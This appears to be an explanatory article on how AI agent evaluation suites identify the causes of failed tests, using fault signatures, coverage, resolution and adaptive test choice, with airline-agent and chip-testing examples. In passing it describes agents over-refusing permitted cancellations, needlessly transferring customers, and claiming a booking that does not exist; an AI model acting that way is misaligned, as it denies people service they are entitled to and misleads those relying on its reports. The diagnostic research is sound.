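# How well AI evaluation suites identify the causes of failure

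## Why one failed test can have many causes

An evaluation suite is a set of tasks with graders that developers run on an AI system to measure its behaviour. Developers usually summarise the results as a pass rate, the share of tests that the system passes. A low pass rate shows that something is wrong but not what, because very different faults can lower it by the same amount.

As a simple example, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests an AI agent on airline customer service. The agent is a language model that can call software tools, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change bookings in a database, and it must follow a written policy. If no part of the trip has been flown, the policy allows a cancellation in any of these cases: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class,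 or the customer's travel insurance covers the reason. The booking software does not check these conditions, so the agent has to check them. It should transfer a customer to a human only when it cannot handle the request itself.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel, the conversation ends, and the booking is still active. The grader compares the database with an answer key in which the booking is cancelled, and it records a fail. At least four things could have happened:

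- The agent has no cancellation tool, because someone left it out of the configuration. The repair is to put it back.
- The agent has the tool but misreads the policy, and takes the 24-hour rule to cover business tickets only. Someone has to reword the clause, or else retrain or replace the model.
- The agent transfers the customer to a human without need. The instruction about transfers has to change.
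- The answer key is wrong. The customer bought an economy ticket a week ago and has no insurance, so the agent was right to refuse. The key needs correcting and the agent should stay as it is.

If the suite has 50 tasks and the agent passes the other 49, the pass rate is 98% in all four cases. A developer who sees only that figure has to guess what to fix, and a wrong guess can do harm. For example, if the answer key is wrong and the developer adjusts the agent until the test passes, the agent will break the airline's policy.

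Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, deliberately inserted faults much like these into a τ²-bench airline agent, one at a time. The unmodified agent passed 25 of 50 hand-written tasks. It passed 27 without its cancellation tool, 28 with the 24-hour clause deleted from its policy, and 26 when instructed to transfer every customer. Each task ran only once, and chance could easily produce differences this large, so the results don't show that the faults helped. But three faults that need different repairs produced almost the same score, and none lowered the score below the unmodified agent's. Wrong answer keys also occur in practice. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned version of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, lists answer keys that cancel flights against the policy as one reason for dropping tasks.

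### Faults, failures and the parts of a test

A failure is an observed unsuccessful test result, whatever caused it. A fault is a cause of failure. In the example, the failure is the fail mark on the cancellation task, and the missing tool is one fault that could have caused it. Either can exist without the other being visible. If no task in the suite asks for a cancellation, the tool can be missing for months without causing a failure. An agent that did everything right can also fail a test because of a fault in the answer key.

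A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a test was passed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends, from the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's actions and observations. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Many graders check only the outcome. In the airline example, the outcome is an active booking every time, but one trace would contain a transfer and another a refusal with a reason.

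The harness is the software around a model that manages its context (the text the model works from), its tools and when it stops. So an "agent" in a results table is always a model plus a harness. Anthropic reserves the term "evaluation harness" for the separate software that runs the tasks and adds up the grades.

### Where a cause can lie

The earliest possible cause of a failed test is the wording of the task. Anthropic describes a case from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, in which a task asked for a script without naming a file path, but the tests looked for it at one particular path. An agent could write a perfect script and still fail. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had language models build new agent tests and then reviewed the drafts. The review found that the instruction left out a rule the agent needed in 220 of 1,451 rounds of building. Because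 these were drafts, the figure indicates how often the mistake arises, not how often it remains in published benchmarks.

A grader can reject good work, as when it imposes a requirement that nobody stated (255 of the same rounds), or accept bad work because it does not check what the task asked for (323 rounds). *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity. Outcome validity means that a positive result shows the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability under test. A bad grader breaks outcome validity, while poor wording or a broken environment breaks task validity.

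The environment is everything the agent acts on, including databases, websites, the machine it runs on and any simulated people. A test can fail because a website limits requests or because files remain from an earlier run. Anthropic warns that one shared limit, such as too little memory, can make several runs fail together, which then looks like repeated evidence against the agent. Simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues report a 40% error rate for the simulated customer in τ-bench's retail tasks, with 12% critical errors. In their new telecom tasks, where software restricts what the customer can do, the figures were 16% and 6%.

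The harness can greatly change a model's score. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that o4-mini, on its high reasoning setting, passed 18% of τ-bench's airline tasks in a general-purpose harness. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page lists a score of 56% for the same model and setting in a tool-calling harness. The gap is too large to attribute to chance on a benchmark of 50 tasks, and someone who had seen only the lower score might well have blamed the model.

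The remaining causes lie in the model and are either a lack of ability or a matter of disposition. A model lacks the ability if it cannot do the task under any reasonable conditions. If the cause is disposition, the model could do the task but does not. Huang and colleagues use the example of a missing report: the agent may have been unable to do a difficult computation, or it may have finished the computation and stopped before saving the file. The failures they collected include five in which an agent kept planning a call but never issued it, and eight in which an agent treated a transfer to a human as the end of the job and left out the closing steps. These look like disposition, but a trace alone is not enough to tell, since an agent that never issues a call might not know how to. Better evidence comes from changing something and seeing the agent succeed. When Yadav deleted the 24-hour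 clause, the agent's results improved by a net four tasks out of the 13 that involve it. Yadav's explanation is that the agent had been applying the clause too widely and refusing too often, which would mean it could already do those tasks.

Finally, a test can fail by chance. Language models give different outputs on different runs, so an agent may pass a task today and fail it tomorrow with nothing changed. Yadav reran the seven airline tasks that involve the cancellation tool three times each, using the unmodified agent. Three of the seven had passed in the main run, but two of those failed every rerun.

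*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines outcome consistency, a measure of how consistently an agent passes or fails the same task. Each task is run several times and scored as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and the scores are averaged over the tasks. An agent that always passes half of the tasks and always fails the other half scores 1, while an agent that passes every task on half of its runs scores 0. Both have a pass rate of 50%, but only the first has a fixed set of failed tasks to investigate.

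These sources of failure can overlap. For a developer, a cause is in practice anything that could be changed to make the failure go away, and one failure may have several. If a model misreads a policy, the wording is a cause if a clearer sentence would fix the problem, and the model's ability is a cause if a stronger model would. Sometimes both are true.

### Measuring what a suite can separate

Two faults from the airline example, the missing cancellation tool and the instruction to transfer every customer, can be examined with two tests. In Test 1, a customer who is entitled to cancel a booking asks to do so, and the grader checks that the booking is cancelled. In Test 2, a customer who is not entitled to cancel makes the same request, and the grader checks that the booking is unchanged.

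| Fault | Test 1: entitled customer | Test 2: customer not entitled |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation tool missing | fail | pass |
| Every customer transferred | fail | pass |

A fault's signature is the pattern of passes and failures it produces across the suite. Both faults here produce a failure on test 1 and a pass on test 2. Test 2 does not help distinguish them because both agents leave the booking alone, though for bad reasons. Yadav likewise observed that when inaction leads to the expected end state, checking that state cannot distinguish doing nothing from doing the right thing.

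Fault coverage is the share of the listed faults that make at least one test fail. Both listed faults make Test 1 fail, so coverage is 100%. With Test 2 alone, coverage would be zero, because neither fault makes it fail.

An ambiguity group is a set of faults that the suite cannot tell apart because they have the same signature. The two faults in the table form one such group.

Diagnostic resolution is the number of distinct signatures among the detected faults, divided by the number of detected faults. In the table, the suite detects both listed faults, but they share one signature, so the resolution is 1/2 and the test results can't show which fault caused a failure.

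A distinguishing test is a test whose result differs between two faults that share a signature. Test 3, in which a customer asks to add a checked bag, is one. An agent without the cancellation tool can still add a bag. An agent that transfers everybody will not. Put it in place of Test 2:

| Fault | Test 1: entitled customer | Test 3: extra bag |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation tool missing | fail | pass |
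| Every customer transferred | fail | fail |

Coverage is still 100%, and the suite is no larger than before. Each of the two detected faults now has its own signature, so resolution has risen to 1.

Changing only the data can change a test's result. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) covers tests in which a model turns a question into a database query. The researchers corrected 48 faulty examples, and in six of them they also had to change the database because the wrong query and the corrected one returned identical results on the existing records. One wrong query ranked times incorrectly, but its results matched those of the corrected query until the researchers inserted a row with the time 11:00.365.

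Both measures depend on the list of faults, so a suite can score perfectly on a short list and still be useless for diagnosing a fault that isn't on it. The tables also cover only the case where one fault is present and each result is stable. With a real agent, every cell is a probability that takes repeated runs to estimate. Two pass/fail tests can separate at most three detected faults.

### What a pass rate is good for

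The pass rate is still useful for several purposes, the most familiar being to rank models. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran 14 models and model variants from 2025 on τ-bench's airline tasks in a single harness. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, GPT-5 on its medium setting 30% and DeepSeek R1 10%. Someone choosing a model for that harness can use this ranking without knowing why any task failed. But the tests have to be sound. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of these tasks, which would rank it above GPT-5.

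Pass rates also track progress. Anthropic recommends that suites for measuring what an agent can do start with a low pass rate, to leave room for improvement. For release decisions, it recommends regression suites of tasks the agent already handles, with a pass rate close to 100%, so that a drop is a reason to stop and investigate. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes the primary purpose of an evaluation suite as giving confidence that a new prompt, tool or model has not made the agent worse.

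But a team that has stopped a release needs to know what to repair, and the pass rate doesn't show that. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) give an example from ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations work, where a 14% success rate doesn't show whether the agent forgot its context, invented a command or never finished. They use "failure signatures" to mean lists of error types found in traces, not patterns of passes and failures. Some of the missing detail is available in the results for individual items, before averaging. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page offers these results for 31 systems on 2,385 items.

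Several kinds of evidence help show how well detailed test results identify causes. Theory from hardware and software testing sets limits on how many faults a set of tests can distinguish and provides methods for choosing the next test, usually assuming that results are stable. Experiments with planted faults are the most direct check because the experimenter knows the true cause, though planted faults may be more clear-cut than naturally occurring ones. Researchers can also repeat or vary a task that an agent has failed, testing one proposed cause at a time, which helps distinguish among ability, disposition and luck. Traces show what the agent did and often where it went wrong, but someone still has to judge why. Statistical models of item-by-item results can find groups of tests whose results are correlated across many systems, but they don't identify what those tests have in common. Case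 reports of disputed failures establish the cause in individual cases, often a problem with the grader or the task, but provide little evidence of how common that cause is.

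## Theory: how many causes a test set can tell apart

Chip makers often have to work back from a list of failed tests to a defect on the chip. One tool for this is the fault dictionary, a table of the test results that each possible fault would produce. To build one, engineers simulate the chip with one fault at a time and record the result of every test. When a real chip fails, they look for the entry that matches its results and examine that part of the chip.

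*Diagnostic Test Pattern Generation and Fault Simulation for Stuck-at and Transition Faults* (Zhang, 2012) gives a small example with four faults and three tests. A 1 means the fault makes the test fail.

| Fault | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| f3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a fault's signature. If a chip has exactly one of these four faults and fails only Test 2, the fault is f2. If it fails only Test 3, the fault could be f3 or f4. The tests detect all four faults, so coverage is 4/4, but there are only three distinct signatures, so resolution is 3/4. This kind of table, called a fault-by-test matrix, can also describe an AI agent, with faults such as a missing tool in the rows and tasks in the columns.

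Software developers use a similar table to find bugs, in a method called spectrum-based fault localisation. Each row is a part of the program, such as a line of code, and a 1 means that the test ran that part. Developers can fill in the table by running each test once, without simulating any faults. They then suspect the parts that ran in a failed test, but less so if those parts also ran in passing tests.

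*A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Program Spectra Diagnosability* (Perez, Abreu and van Deursen, 2019) describes a 12-line program that measures distance to the ground but subtracts two sensor readings in the wrong order. Four tests together run every branch of the program, and one fails. No passing test follows the same path as the failing one, so a developer would have to inspect six of the 12 lines. A fifth test that followed that path and passed would leave fewer lines to inspect, even though it would not increase coverage.

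### How many signatures there can be

A pass/fail test has two possible results, so n tests have 2ⁿ possible patterns of results. A system without faults passes every test, which leaves at most 2ⁿ − 1 patterns for telling detected faults apart, or 7 for three tests and 1,023 for ten. The pass rate depends only on how many tests failed, so it can take only n + 1 values, or 4 for three tests and 11 for ten.

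These are upper limits, and real tests usually separate fewer faults. *Compaction of Diagnostic Test Set for a Full-Response Dictionary* (Shukoor and Agrawal, 2009) uses a set of standard benchmark circuits, the smallest of which, c17, has 22 listed faults. By the count above, five pass/fail tests could separate them, since 2⁵ − 1 is 31. Shukoor and Agrawal used six, even though their test results were more detailed than pass or fail.

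The extra detail came from recording which of the circuit's outputs were wrong. In Zhang's example, f3 and f4 both make Test 3 fail, but f3 corrupts the second output and f4 the first. A dictionary that stores the outputs separates them, which raises resolution to 4/4. If each test has k distinguishable results, the limit rises from 2ⁿ − 1 to kⁿ − 1. Pomeranz and Reddy, in *A Same/Different Fault Dictionary*, keep a single yes/no entry per test but compare the output with a baseline chosen in advance instead of the correct output. A well-chosen baseline can separate more faults than pass/fail results can.

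If evaluators of an airline agent recorded whether it transferred the customer, as well as whether the booking was right, they could tell a needless transfer from a wrong refusal without adding any tasks.

### Six faults and three tests

Suppose a system can have any one of six faults, A to F, and a suite can have only three tests. The table gives the signatures for three possible suites. In the broad suite, every test fails for every fault. The narrow suite has one test each for A, B and C. In the overlapping suite, each test fails for three of the six faults.

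| Fault | Broad suite | Narrow suite | Overlapping suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 111 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 111 | 010 | 010 |
| C | 111 | 001 | 001 |
| D | 111 | 000 | 110 |
| E | 111 | 000 | 101 |
| F | 111 | 000 | 011 |

The broad suite has coverage of 6/6 and resolution of 1/6. It detects every fault, but a failure could have any of the six causes. The narrow suite has coverage of 3/6 and resolution of 3/3. It identifies A, B and C exactly and misses D, E and F.

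The overlapping suite scores 6/6 on both measures. However, its pass rate alone sorts the six separable faults into only two groups, because A, B and C all give 67% and D, E and F all give 33%.

### When coverage and resolution conflict

The broad and narrow suites suggest that a suite must lose resolution to gain coverage, and adding a broad test to the narrow suite seems to confirm this. The signatures become 1001 for A, 0101 for B, 0011 for C and 0001 for D, E and F, so coverage rises from 3/6 to 6/6 and resolution falls from 3/3 to 4/6.

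But adding a test only adds a digit to each signature, so if results are stable, faults that had different signatures still do. Resolution fell here because D, E and F now count as detected but share one signature. Before, a developer whose system had fault D would have seen three passes and shipped it. Now the developer would know that something is wrong and that the cause could be D, E or F. The suite is better even though its resolution is lower, so the ratio is a fair comparison only between suites that detect the same faults.

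When the number of tests is fixed, detecting more faults can mean identifying fewer of them. Suppose a team can run three tests, chosen from the three narrow ones and the broad one. If it replaces the narrow test for C with the broad test, it detects all six faults, but C now has the same signature as D, E and F, and only A and B have unique signatures. The overlapping suite would avoid this conflict, if somebody could build it. No suite of two tests can avoid it, because two tests give only three signatures for detected faults. If all six faults are detected, at most two can have unique signatures. If the team accepts missing three faults, it can identify the other three exactly.

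Coverage and resolution also conflict when only certain kinds of test are available. A τ²-bench airline task involves the policy, the database, the tools and the simulated customer together, and a fault in any of them can make the task fail. A team that has only long tasks like this will tend to get high coverage and low resolution, however many it runs.

Chip makers run fewer tests by testing in two stages. Shukoor and Agrawal point out that every chip needs the short set of tests that detects faults, but only failed chips need the extra tests for diagnosis. A team could do the same with an AI agent by running a few broad tasks on every release and narrower ones only after a failure.

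### Several faults at once

So far we have assumed that each system has exactly one fault. Zhang describes this as a popular assumption that keeps the mathematics manageable. It is often wrong. Perez and colleagues cite earlier work in which 20% of bug-fixing tasks in open-source projects involved more than one fault. An AI agent that fails 25 of 50 tasks, as Yadav's unmodified airline agent did, could easily have several faults.

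In the overlapping suite, a system with both A and B fails Tests 1 and 2 and passes Test 3, just as a system with only D does. If a test fails whenever any fault that breaks it is present, this pattern (110) fits five combinations: D alone, A with B, A with D, B with D, and all three together. The pattern 111, which none of the six faults produces alone, fits 45 combinations. The suite had perfect resolution only because the list of possible causes included single faults and not combinations of them.

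Six narrow tests, one for each fault, would separate all 63 (2⁶ − 1) combinations, because each test would fail only when its own fault was present. No smaller set could do this, since five pass/fail tests have only 32 possible results. Overlapping tests therefore let a suite use fewer tests when faults occur one at a time, but narrow tests are safer when several occur together.

Narrow tests also have a weakness, because they can miss failures that occur only when two parts of a system act together. Perez and colleagues describe a drone program in which the function for descending works in metres and the function for climbing works in feet. Four tests run every branch of both functions, and all pass. Only a test that uses both functions in one flight can expose the mismatch.

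One fault can also hide another. In the earlier airline example, the agent that transfers everybody fails both the cancellation test and the extra-bag test. If its cancellation tool is also missing, it still fails both, so the developer can't detect the missing tool from the results. The developer finds out after fixing the transfer instruction and running the tests again.

Software tools can handle several faults by looking for the smallest sets of components that explain all the failures. Perez and colleagues illustrate this with three components and four tests, where a 1 means that the test ran the component:

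| Component | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result | fail | fail | fail | pass |

Test 3 failed and ran only c1, so c1 must be faulty. Test 2 failed and ran c2 and c3 but not c1, so at least one of those two must also be faulty. Test 4 ran c3 and passed, so c2 is more likely to be faulty than c3. But Test 4 also ran c1, so c1 must sometimes work despite being faulty. Perez and colleagues account for this with "goodness", the probability that a faulty component behaves normally in a given test.

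### Results that vary between runs

AI agents behave like c1 most of the time, so each 0 or 1 in the matrix becomes a failure rate.

Suppose an agent fails a task on 20% of runs if it has fault X and on 60% if it has fault Y. A developer runs the task several times and blames Y if the number of failures reaches a cut-off. The binomial distribution gives the chance of a wrong answer:

| Runs | Cut-off for blaming Y | Wrong if the fault is X | Wrong if the fault is Y |
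|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 failure | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 4 failures | 12% | 5% |
| 20 | 8 failures | 3% | 2% |

The two rates here, 20% and 60%, are far enough apart that the developer needs about 14 runs to separate them with about a 5% chance of error either way. Separating 40% from 50% with the same chance of error would take roughly 270 runs. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap takes about four times as many.

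The chance of an error also grows with the number of tests in a suite. Suppose that each 1 in the overlapping suite stands for a failure rate of 60% and each 0 for 20%. A system with fault A then produces the signature 100 only 73% of the time with ten runs of each test, and 92% of the time with twenty. When a suite uses nearly all of its possible signatures, one wrong digit is enough to cause a misdiagnosis. Here, it would change 100 to 110 or 101, the signatures of D and E, or to 000, which looks like a healthy system.

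Variable results can help separate two faults that break the same tests at different rates. The faults share a signature in a pass/fail matrix, but enough repeated runs can reveal the difference in rates. The limit of 2ⁿ − 1 then no longer applies, and the number of runs becomes the main constraint.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but a shared memory limit would violate that assumption. Repeating a task also doesn't correct for a wrong answer key, which causes the same grading error each time.

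### Density, diversity and uniqueness

Counting signatures requires a list of faults. For ordinary software, Perez and colleagues propose a measure that needs only the record of which tests ran which components. They call it DDU, for density, diversity and uniqueness, and it ranges from 0 to 1:

DDU = (1 − |1 − 2ρ|) × G × U

- Density, ρ, is the share of 1s in the matrix. The first factor is highest when ρ is one half, and it is zero if the matrix is all 0s or all 1s.
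- Diversity, G, is the probability that two tests picked at random ran different sets of components. It equals 1 − Σn(n − 1) / (N(N − 1)), where N is the number of tests and n is the number of tests in each set of identical ones.
- Uniqueness, U, is the number of different rows divided by the number of components. Components with the same row form an ambiguity group.

Information theory favors a density near one half. If one of six equally likely faults is present and a test fails for three of them, either result rules out three faults. The test yields one bit of information, the most a pass/fail test can. A test that fails for only one of the six yields 0.65 bits on average, because it usually passes and rules out just one fault. A test that fails for all six yields no information. Identifying one fault among six takes about 2.6 bits. Three overlapping tests can provide that much, but three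 tests that each fail for only one fault cannot.

The best density is higher when a failure needs several components together. It is about 0.71 if a test fails only when it runs two particular components, and about 0.84 if it takes four. Perez and colleagues still recommend 0.5, because a developer seldom knows in advance how many components a fault involves.

A test suite can score well on density alone with useless tests, such as many copies of a test that runs half the program. Diversity and uniqueness are meant to prevent this. An ideal matrix would include a test for every combination of components, but that takes 2ᴹ − 1 tests for M components, which is more than a billion for 30 components.

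Perez and colleagues tried the measure on Defects4J, a collection of 357 real bugs from five open-source projects. For each bug, they used the test generator EvoSuite to build two suites from the corrected program, one to maximise DDU and the other to maximise branch coverage, the share of the program's branches that the tests run. They then ran both suites on the faulty version, so that any failure came from the bug. They measured effort as the share of the program that a developer would inspect, starting with the most suspicious parts, before reaching the fault.

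DDU suites reduced effort by 34% on average compared with branch-coverage suites. Perez and colleagues describe this as a 34% gain in fault-localisation accuracy. Median effort was 0.10 with DDU suites and 0.31 with branch-coverage suites, and the faulty component ranked first for 26.3% of bugs instead of 6.3%. The reduction was 17% compared with suites built to catch small artificial changes to the program.

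The result covers only 186 of the 357 bugs, because the researchers dropped cases where, for example, EvoSuite produced no working suite or the generated tests did not fail. It therefore measures how well a suite helps locate a bug it has already detected. The DDU suites were larger, with a median of 374 tests against 291, which may account for part of the gain. They also had lower branch coverage, 0.75 against 0.85. EvoSuite had the same ten minutes for each suite, so improving DDU seems to conflict with improving coverage when time is fixed.

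In *Diagnosing Software Faults Using Multiverse Analysis*, Chatterjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) object that DDU does not account for the sizes of ambiguity groups. Six components might fall into groups of four, one and one, or into three groups of two. Uniqueness and diagnostic resolution would both be 3/6 in either case, but a developer might have to inspect three fault-free components in the first case and never more than one in the second. They instead assume each component in turn is faulty and calculate the share of the other components that a developer might inspect before it. They average this wasted effort over all components, counting a component that no test runs as the worst case. The groups of four, one and one score 2/5, and the three pairs score 1/5, where lower is better.

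Both measures can be applied to the six-fault example by treating each fault as a component:

| Suite | Coverage | Resolution | DDU (higher is better) | Wasted effort (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 6/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Narrow | 3/6 | 3/3 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Narrow plus one broad test | 6/6 | 4/6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Overlapping | 6/6 | 6/6 | 1 | 0 |

Adding a broad test to the narrow suite improves DDU and wasted effort but worsens resolution. DDU and wasted effort both divide by the total number of components, detected or not, so detecting more faults does not worsen a suite's score on either measure.

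The evidence that the newer measure works better in practice is mixed. Chatterjee and colleagues' abstract reports an average reduction in effort of over 16% compared with DDU "for more than 92% of the instances". In their results table, the newer measure required less effort than DDU in 55% of cases, the same in 14% and more in 32%. The 16% average seems to leave out the roughly 7% of cases in which DDU did far better. With the newer measure, the faulty component was among the top five suspects in 34% of cases, compared with 24% with DDU.

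### What happens when a suite shrinks

Large suites are expensive to run, so teams often look for tests to remove. A common rule is to keep coverage the same, but this can reduce resolution. In the narrow suite with one broad test, the broad test detects all six faults by itself, so a team following the rule could delete the other three tests. Coverage would stay at 6/6, but resolution would drop from 4/6 to 1/6.

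Shukoor and Agrawal measured the effect on real circuit designs. For each circuit, they started with a large set of tests and found a minimal subset that still detected every fault on their list. They then added back just enough tests to tell faults apart as well as the large set did. The table shows four of their twelve circuits.

| Circuit | Faults | Tests in the large set | Tests that detect every fault | Faults without a unique signature | Tests after adding some back | Faults without a unique signature |
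|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c17 | 22 | 32 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| c432 | 520 | 2,036 | 30 | 153 | 51 | 32 |
| c1355 | 1,566 | 903 | 84 | 1,172 | 86 | 1,169 |
| c7552 | 7,419 | 4,924 | 122 | 1,966 | 153 | 1,821 |

Every row has complete coverage, but the number of faults without a unique signature varies widely. In c432, cutting 2,036 tests to 30 left 153 faults sharing signatures. Adding 21 tests reduced that number to 32, recovering most of the lost separation while still discarding over 97% of the original tests. In c1355, shrinking the set barely affected diagnosis because the large set was already poor at it. Three quarters of the faults shared a signature whichever tests the researchers kept. Either the large set lacked the right tests, or many of the faults are equivalent, meaning no test could separate them.

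The evidence from software is less direct. Perez and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a trade-off between removing tests and locating faults. They add that current methods often delete tests that run the same code as another test, which can improve diversity but ignores density and uniqueness. They suggest that reduction methods also be required to preserve DDU.

The same risk applies to a shortened AI benchmark. Because the pass rate takes so few values, a small subset of tasks might closely reproduce a model's overall pass rate and still merge many signatures, and comparing pass rates would not reveal the loss.

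### What does not carry over to AI systems

The counting limits hold for any pass/fail suite, as does the rule that adding a test never merges two signatures. The fault list is much harder to transfer to language models. Zhang's dictionaries mostly assume that a fault is one signal line stuck at 0 or 1. A circuit has a finite number of lines, so an engineer can list every such fault, but nobody can list every way a language model might misread a policy or every sentence in a prompt that might mislead it.

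An unlisted fault can look like a listed one. In the overlapping suite, the six faults use six of the seven available signatures. A seventh fault that breaks Tests 1 and 2 would be mistaken for D, and only a fault that breaks all three tests would be recognised as unlisted. Chip makers also have this problem. Zhang notes that real defects often do not behave like the simulated faults, so engineers use further methods to find the closest entry. A closest match is weaker evidence than an exact match, but it may be the only kind available for an AI agent whose results vary.

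Filling in the matrix also takes far more work for AI systems than for circuits. A simulator computes exactly how each circuit fault affects each test. For an agent, someone has to plant each fault and run the tasks, usually several times. Testing 20 faults on 50 tasks, with ten runs of each combination, would take 10,000 agent runs, and the results would still be estimates.

DDU doesn't require the fault list, but it needs tests that run different components. That works for some parts of an agent, since the harness can record which tools each task used. But every task uses the model, so a table that treats the model as one component would have a 1 for it in every column and wouldn't show which ability or habit inside the model was at fault. Developers could replace components with the skills each task seems to need, but they would have to infer those skills.

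Circuit and software studies also usually start with trustworthy expected results. Simulation supplies the correct output of a circuit, and the corrected programs supplied it for the Defects4J tests. In an AI suite the answer key may be wrong, and each wrong key is another possible fault. A wrong key for Test 1 of the overlapping suite makes a sound agent fail only that test, which is also the signature of fault A. A fourth test could separate wrong keys from the six agent faults, because four tests form six pairs and each agent fault could break a different pair. A single failed test would then indicate a wrong key for that test, provided that the results are stable and only one fault is present.

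## Theory: choosing new tests that separate identical failures

If two faults have the same signature and test results are stable, rerunning the same tests will never show which fault is present. Many new tests won't help either. In the airline example, a second cancellation task would fail whether the agent lacked the cancellation tool or transferred every customer. Separating the two faults required a distinguishing test, the extra-bag task.

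A developer can look for such a test in five steps:

1. List the faults that could explain the failure, and group those that share a signature.
2. Propose candidate tests. A candidate can be a new task, the old task with one part replaced, or the old task with different data.
3. Predict or measure the result of each candidate under each fault.
4. Choose the candidate with the largest expected drop in entropy.
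5. Run it, rule out the faults that don't fit the result, and repeat until no candidate splits a remaining group.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If each possible fault has a probability p, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. It is 2 bits for four equally likely faults and 0 when only one fault is left. The expected drop is the average fall in entropy over a test's possible results, weighted by how likely each result is.

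The predictions in step 3 take little effort, but their accuracy depends on how well the developer understands the system. To measure a result instead, the developer has to plant the fault and run the candidate test.

### Four causes of a missing report

Huang and colleagues' example of a missing report had two possible causes, and it is easy to think of more. Suppose an agent has to compute some figures and save them in a report, and the grader finds no file. The cause could be any of these:

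- P: the computation is too hard for the agent.
- Q: the agent finishes the computation but stops before saving.
- R: the environment blocks the write, perhaps because the folder is read-only.
- S: the grader checks the wrong path.

All four produce the same failure. The developer considers three new tests. Test 1 keeps the instruction to save a report but makes the computation trivial. Test 2 replaces the agent with a correct reference script and keeps the same grader. Test 3 also runs the script, but a person looks for the file by hand.

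| Cause | Original task | Test 1: trivial computation | Test 2: script, same grader | Test 3: script, checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Q | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| R | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| S | fail | fail | fail | pass |

If the four causes are equally likely, the developer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Test 2 divides the causes into two pairs, so it yields 1 bit. Tests 1 and 3 each separate one cause from the other three, so each yields 0.81 bits. The developer therefore runs Test 2 first and needs only one more test to identify the cause. If Test 2 passes, Test 1 separates the remaining causes, P and Q. If it fails, Test 3 separates R and S.

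A developer who had to choose the tests in advance would need all three. P and Q have the same signature without Test 1, Q and S without Test 2, and R and S without Test 3.

Adaptive testing saves more when the list of causes is longer. The first of the three tests replaces the computation with one the developer trusts, the second replaces the whole agent, and the third replaces the grader as well. With the causes in the order P, Q, S, R, each test divides the list at one point. For 16 causes ordered in this way, a fixed set needs 15 tests, but a developer testing adaptively can halve the remaining causes each time and finish in four. However, the tests in a fixed set can run at the same time, and giving different systems the same tests makes their results comparable.

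The best first test depends on how likely each cause is. Suppose past failures suggest a 70% chance of P and 10% for each of the others. Test 1 now yields 0.88 bits, Test 2 yields 0.72 and Test 3 yields 0.47. Starting with Test 1 takes 1.5 tests on average instead of two, although it sometimes takes all three. The tests also differ in cost, since Test 1 runs the agent, probably several times, while Test 2 runs a script once. A developer might reasonably choose the test with the largest drop in uncertainty per dollar.

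A single run provides less information when results vary between runs. In the earlier example, an agent failed a task on 20% of runs with fault X and on 60% with fault Y. If X and Y are equally likely, one run lowers the entropy by only 0.12 bits on average.

The adaptive order also works if several of the four causes are present, as long as a test fails whenever any cause that breaks it is present. Test 2 fails only if R or S is present, and Test 3 then fails only if R is present. If Test 2 passes, R and S are both absent, so Test 1 fails only if Q is present. The developer always finds a real cause, and can fix it and repeat the process if the report is still missing.

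A cause that isn't on the list can lead to a wrong diagnosis. If the original failure was bad luck, the agent will probably pass Test 1 and the script will pass Test 2, so the developer will blame P. Rerunning the original task first makes this mistake less likely, but it won't help if the instruction never said where to save the report. In that case, the agent saves its report somewhere else and fails Test 1. The script passes Test 2 because its author knows the path, so the developer blames Q.

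### Faults that no task can separate

Chip makers have software that searches for tests to distinguish faults, a process called diagnostic test generation, which is the subject of Zhang's work. To separate two faults, the software simulates two copies of the circuit, one with each fault, and looks for an input that gives them different outputs. Engineers then simulate the new test under the other faults, because it may split further groups. They only need to search for tests to separate pairs that still share a signature. This saves a lot of work, since the 7,419 faults in the c7552 circuit form about 27.5 million pairs.

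Sometimes the software proves that no such input exists, so the two faults are equivalent in their effect on the circuit's outputs. The search can also run out of time before it finds an input or proves that none exists.

For ordinary software, no general method can decide whether two faulty programs behave identically on every input. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, as Shin, Yoo and Bae (2017) point out in *A Theoretical and Empirical Study of Diversity-aware Mutation Adequacy Criterion*. Checking 100 faulty versions against the original program takes up to 100 comparisons, and also checking them against each other brings the total to as many as 5,050.

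A developer who can't find a task that distinguishes two possible causes of an AI agent's failure usually can't prove that no such task exists. But sometimes they can tell from how the system works. In the missing-report example, suppose that either the agent stopped before saving the file, or it called the save tool and the harness dropped the call. Either fault makes every task that requires a saved file fail and leaves all other tasks unaffected. As long as the developer can change only the task and the grader checks only for the file, no new task can tell the two faults apart.

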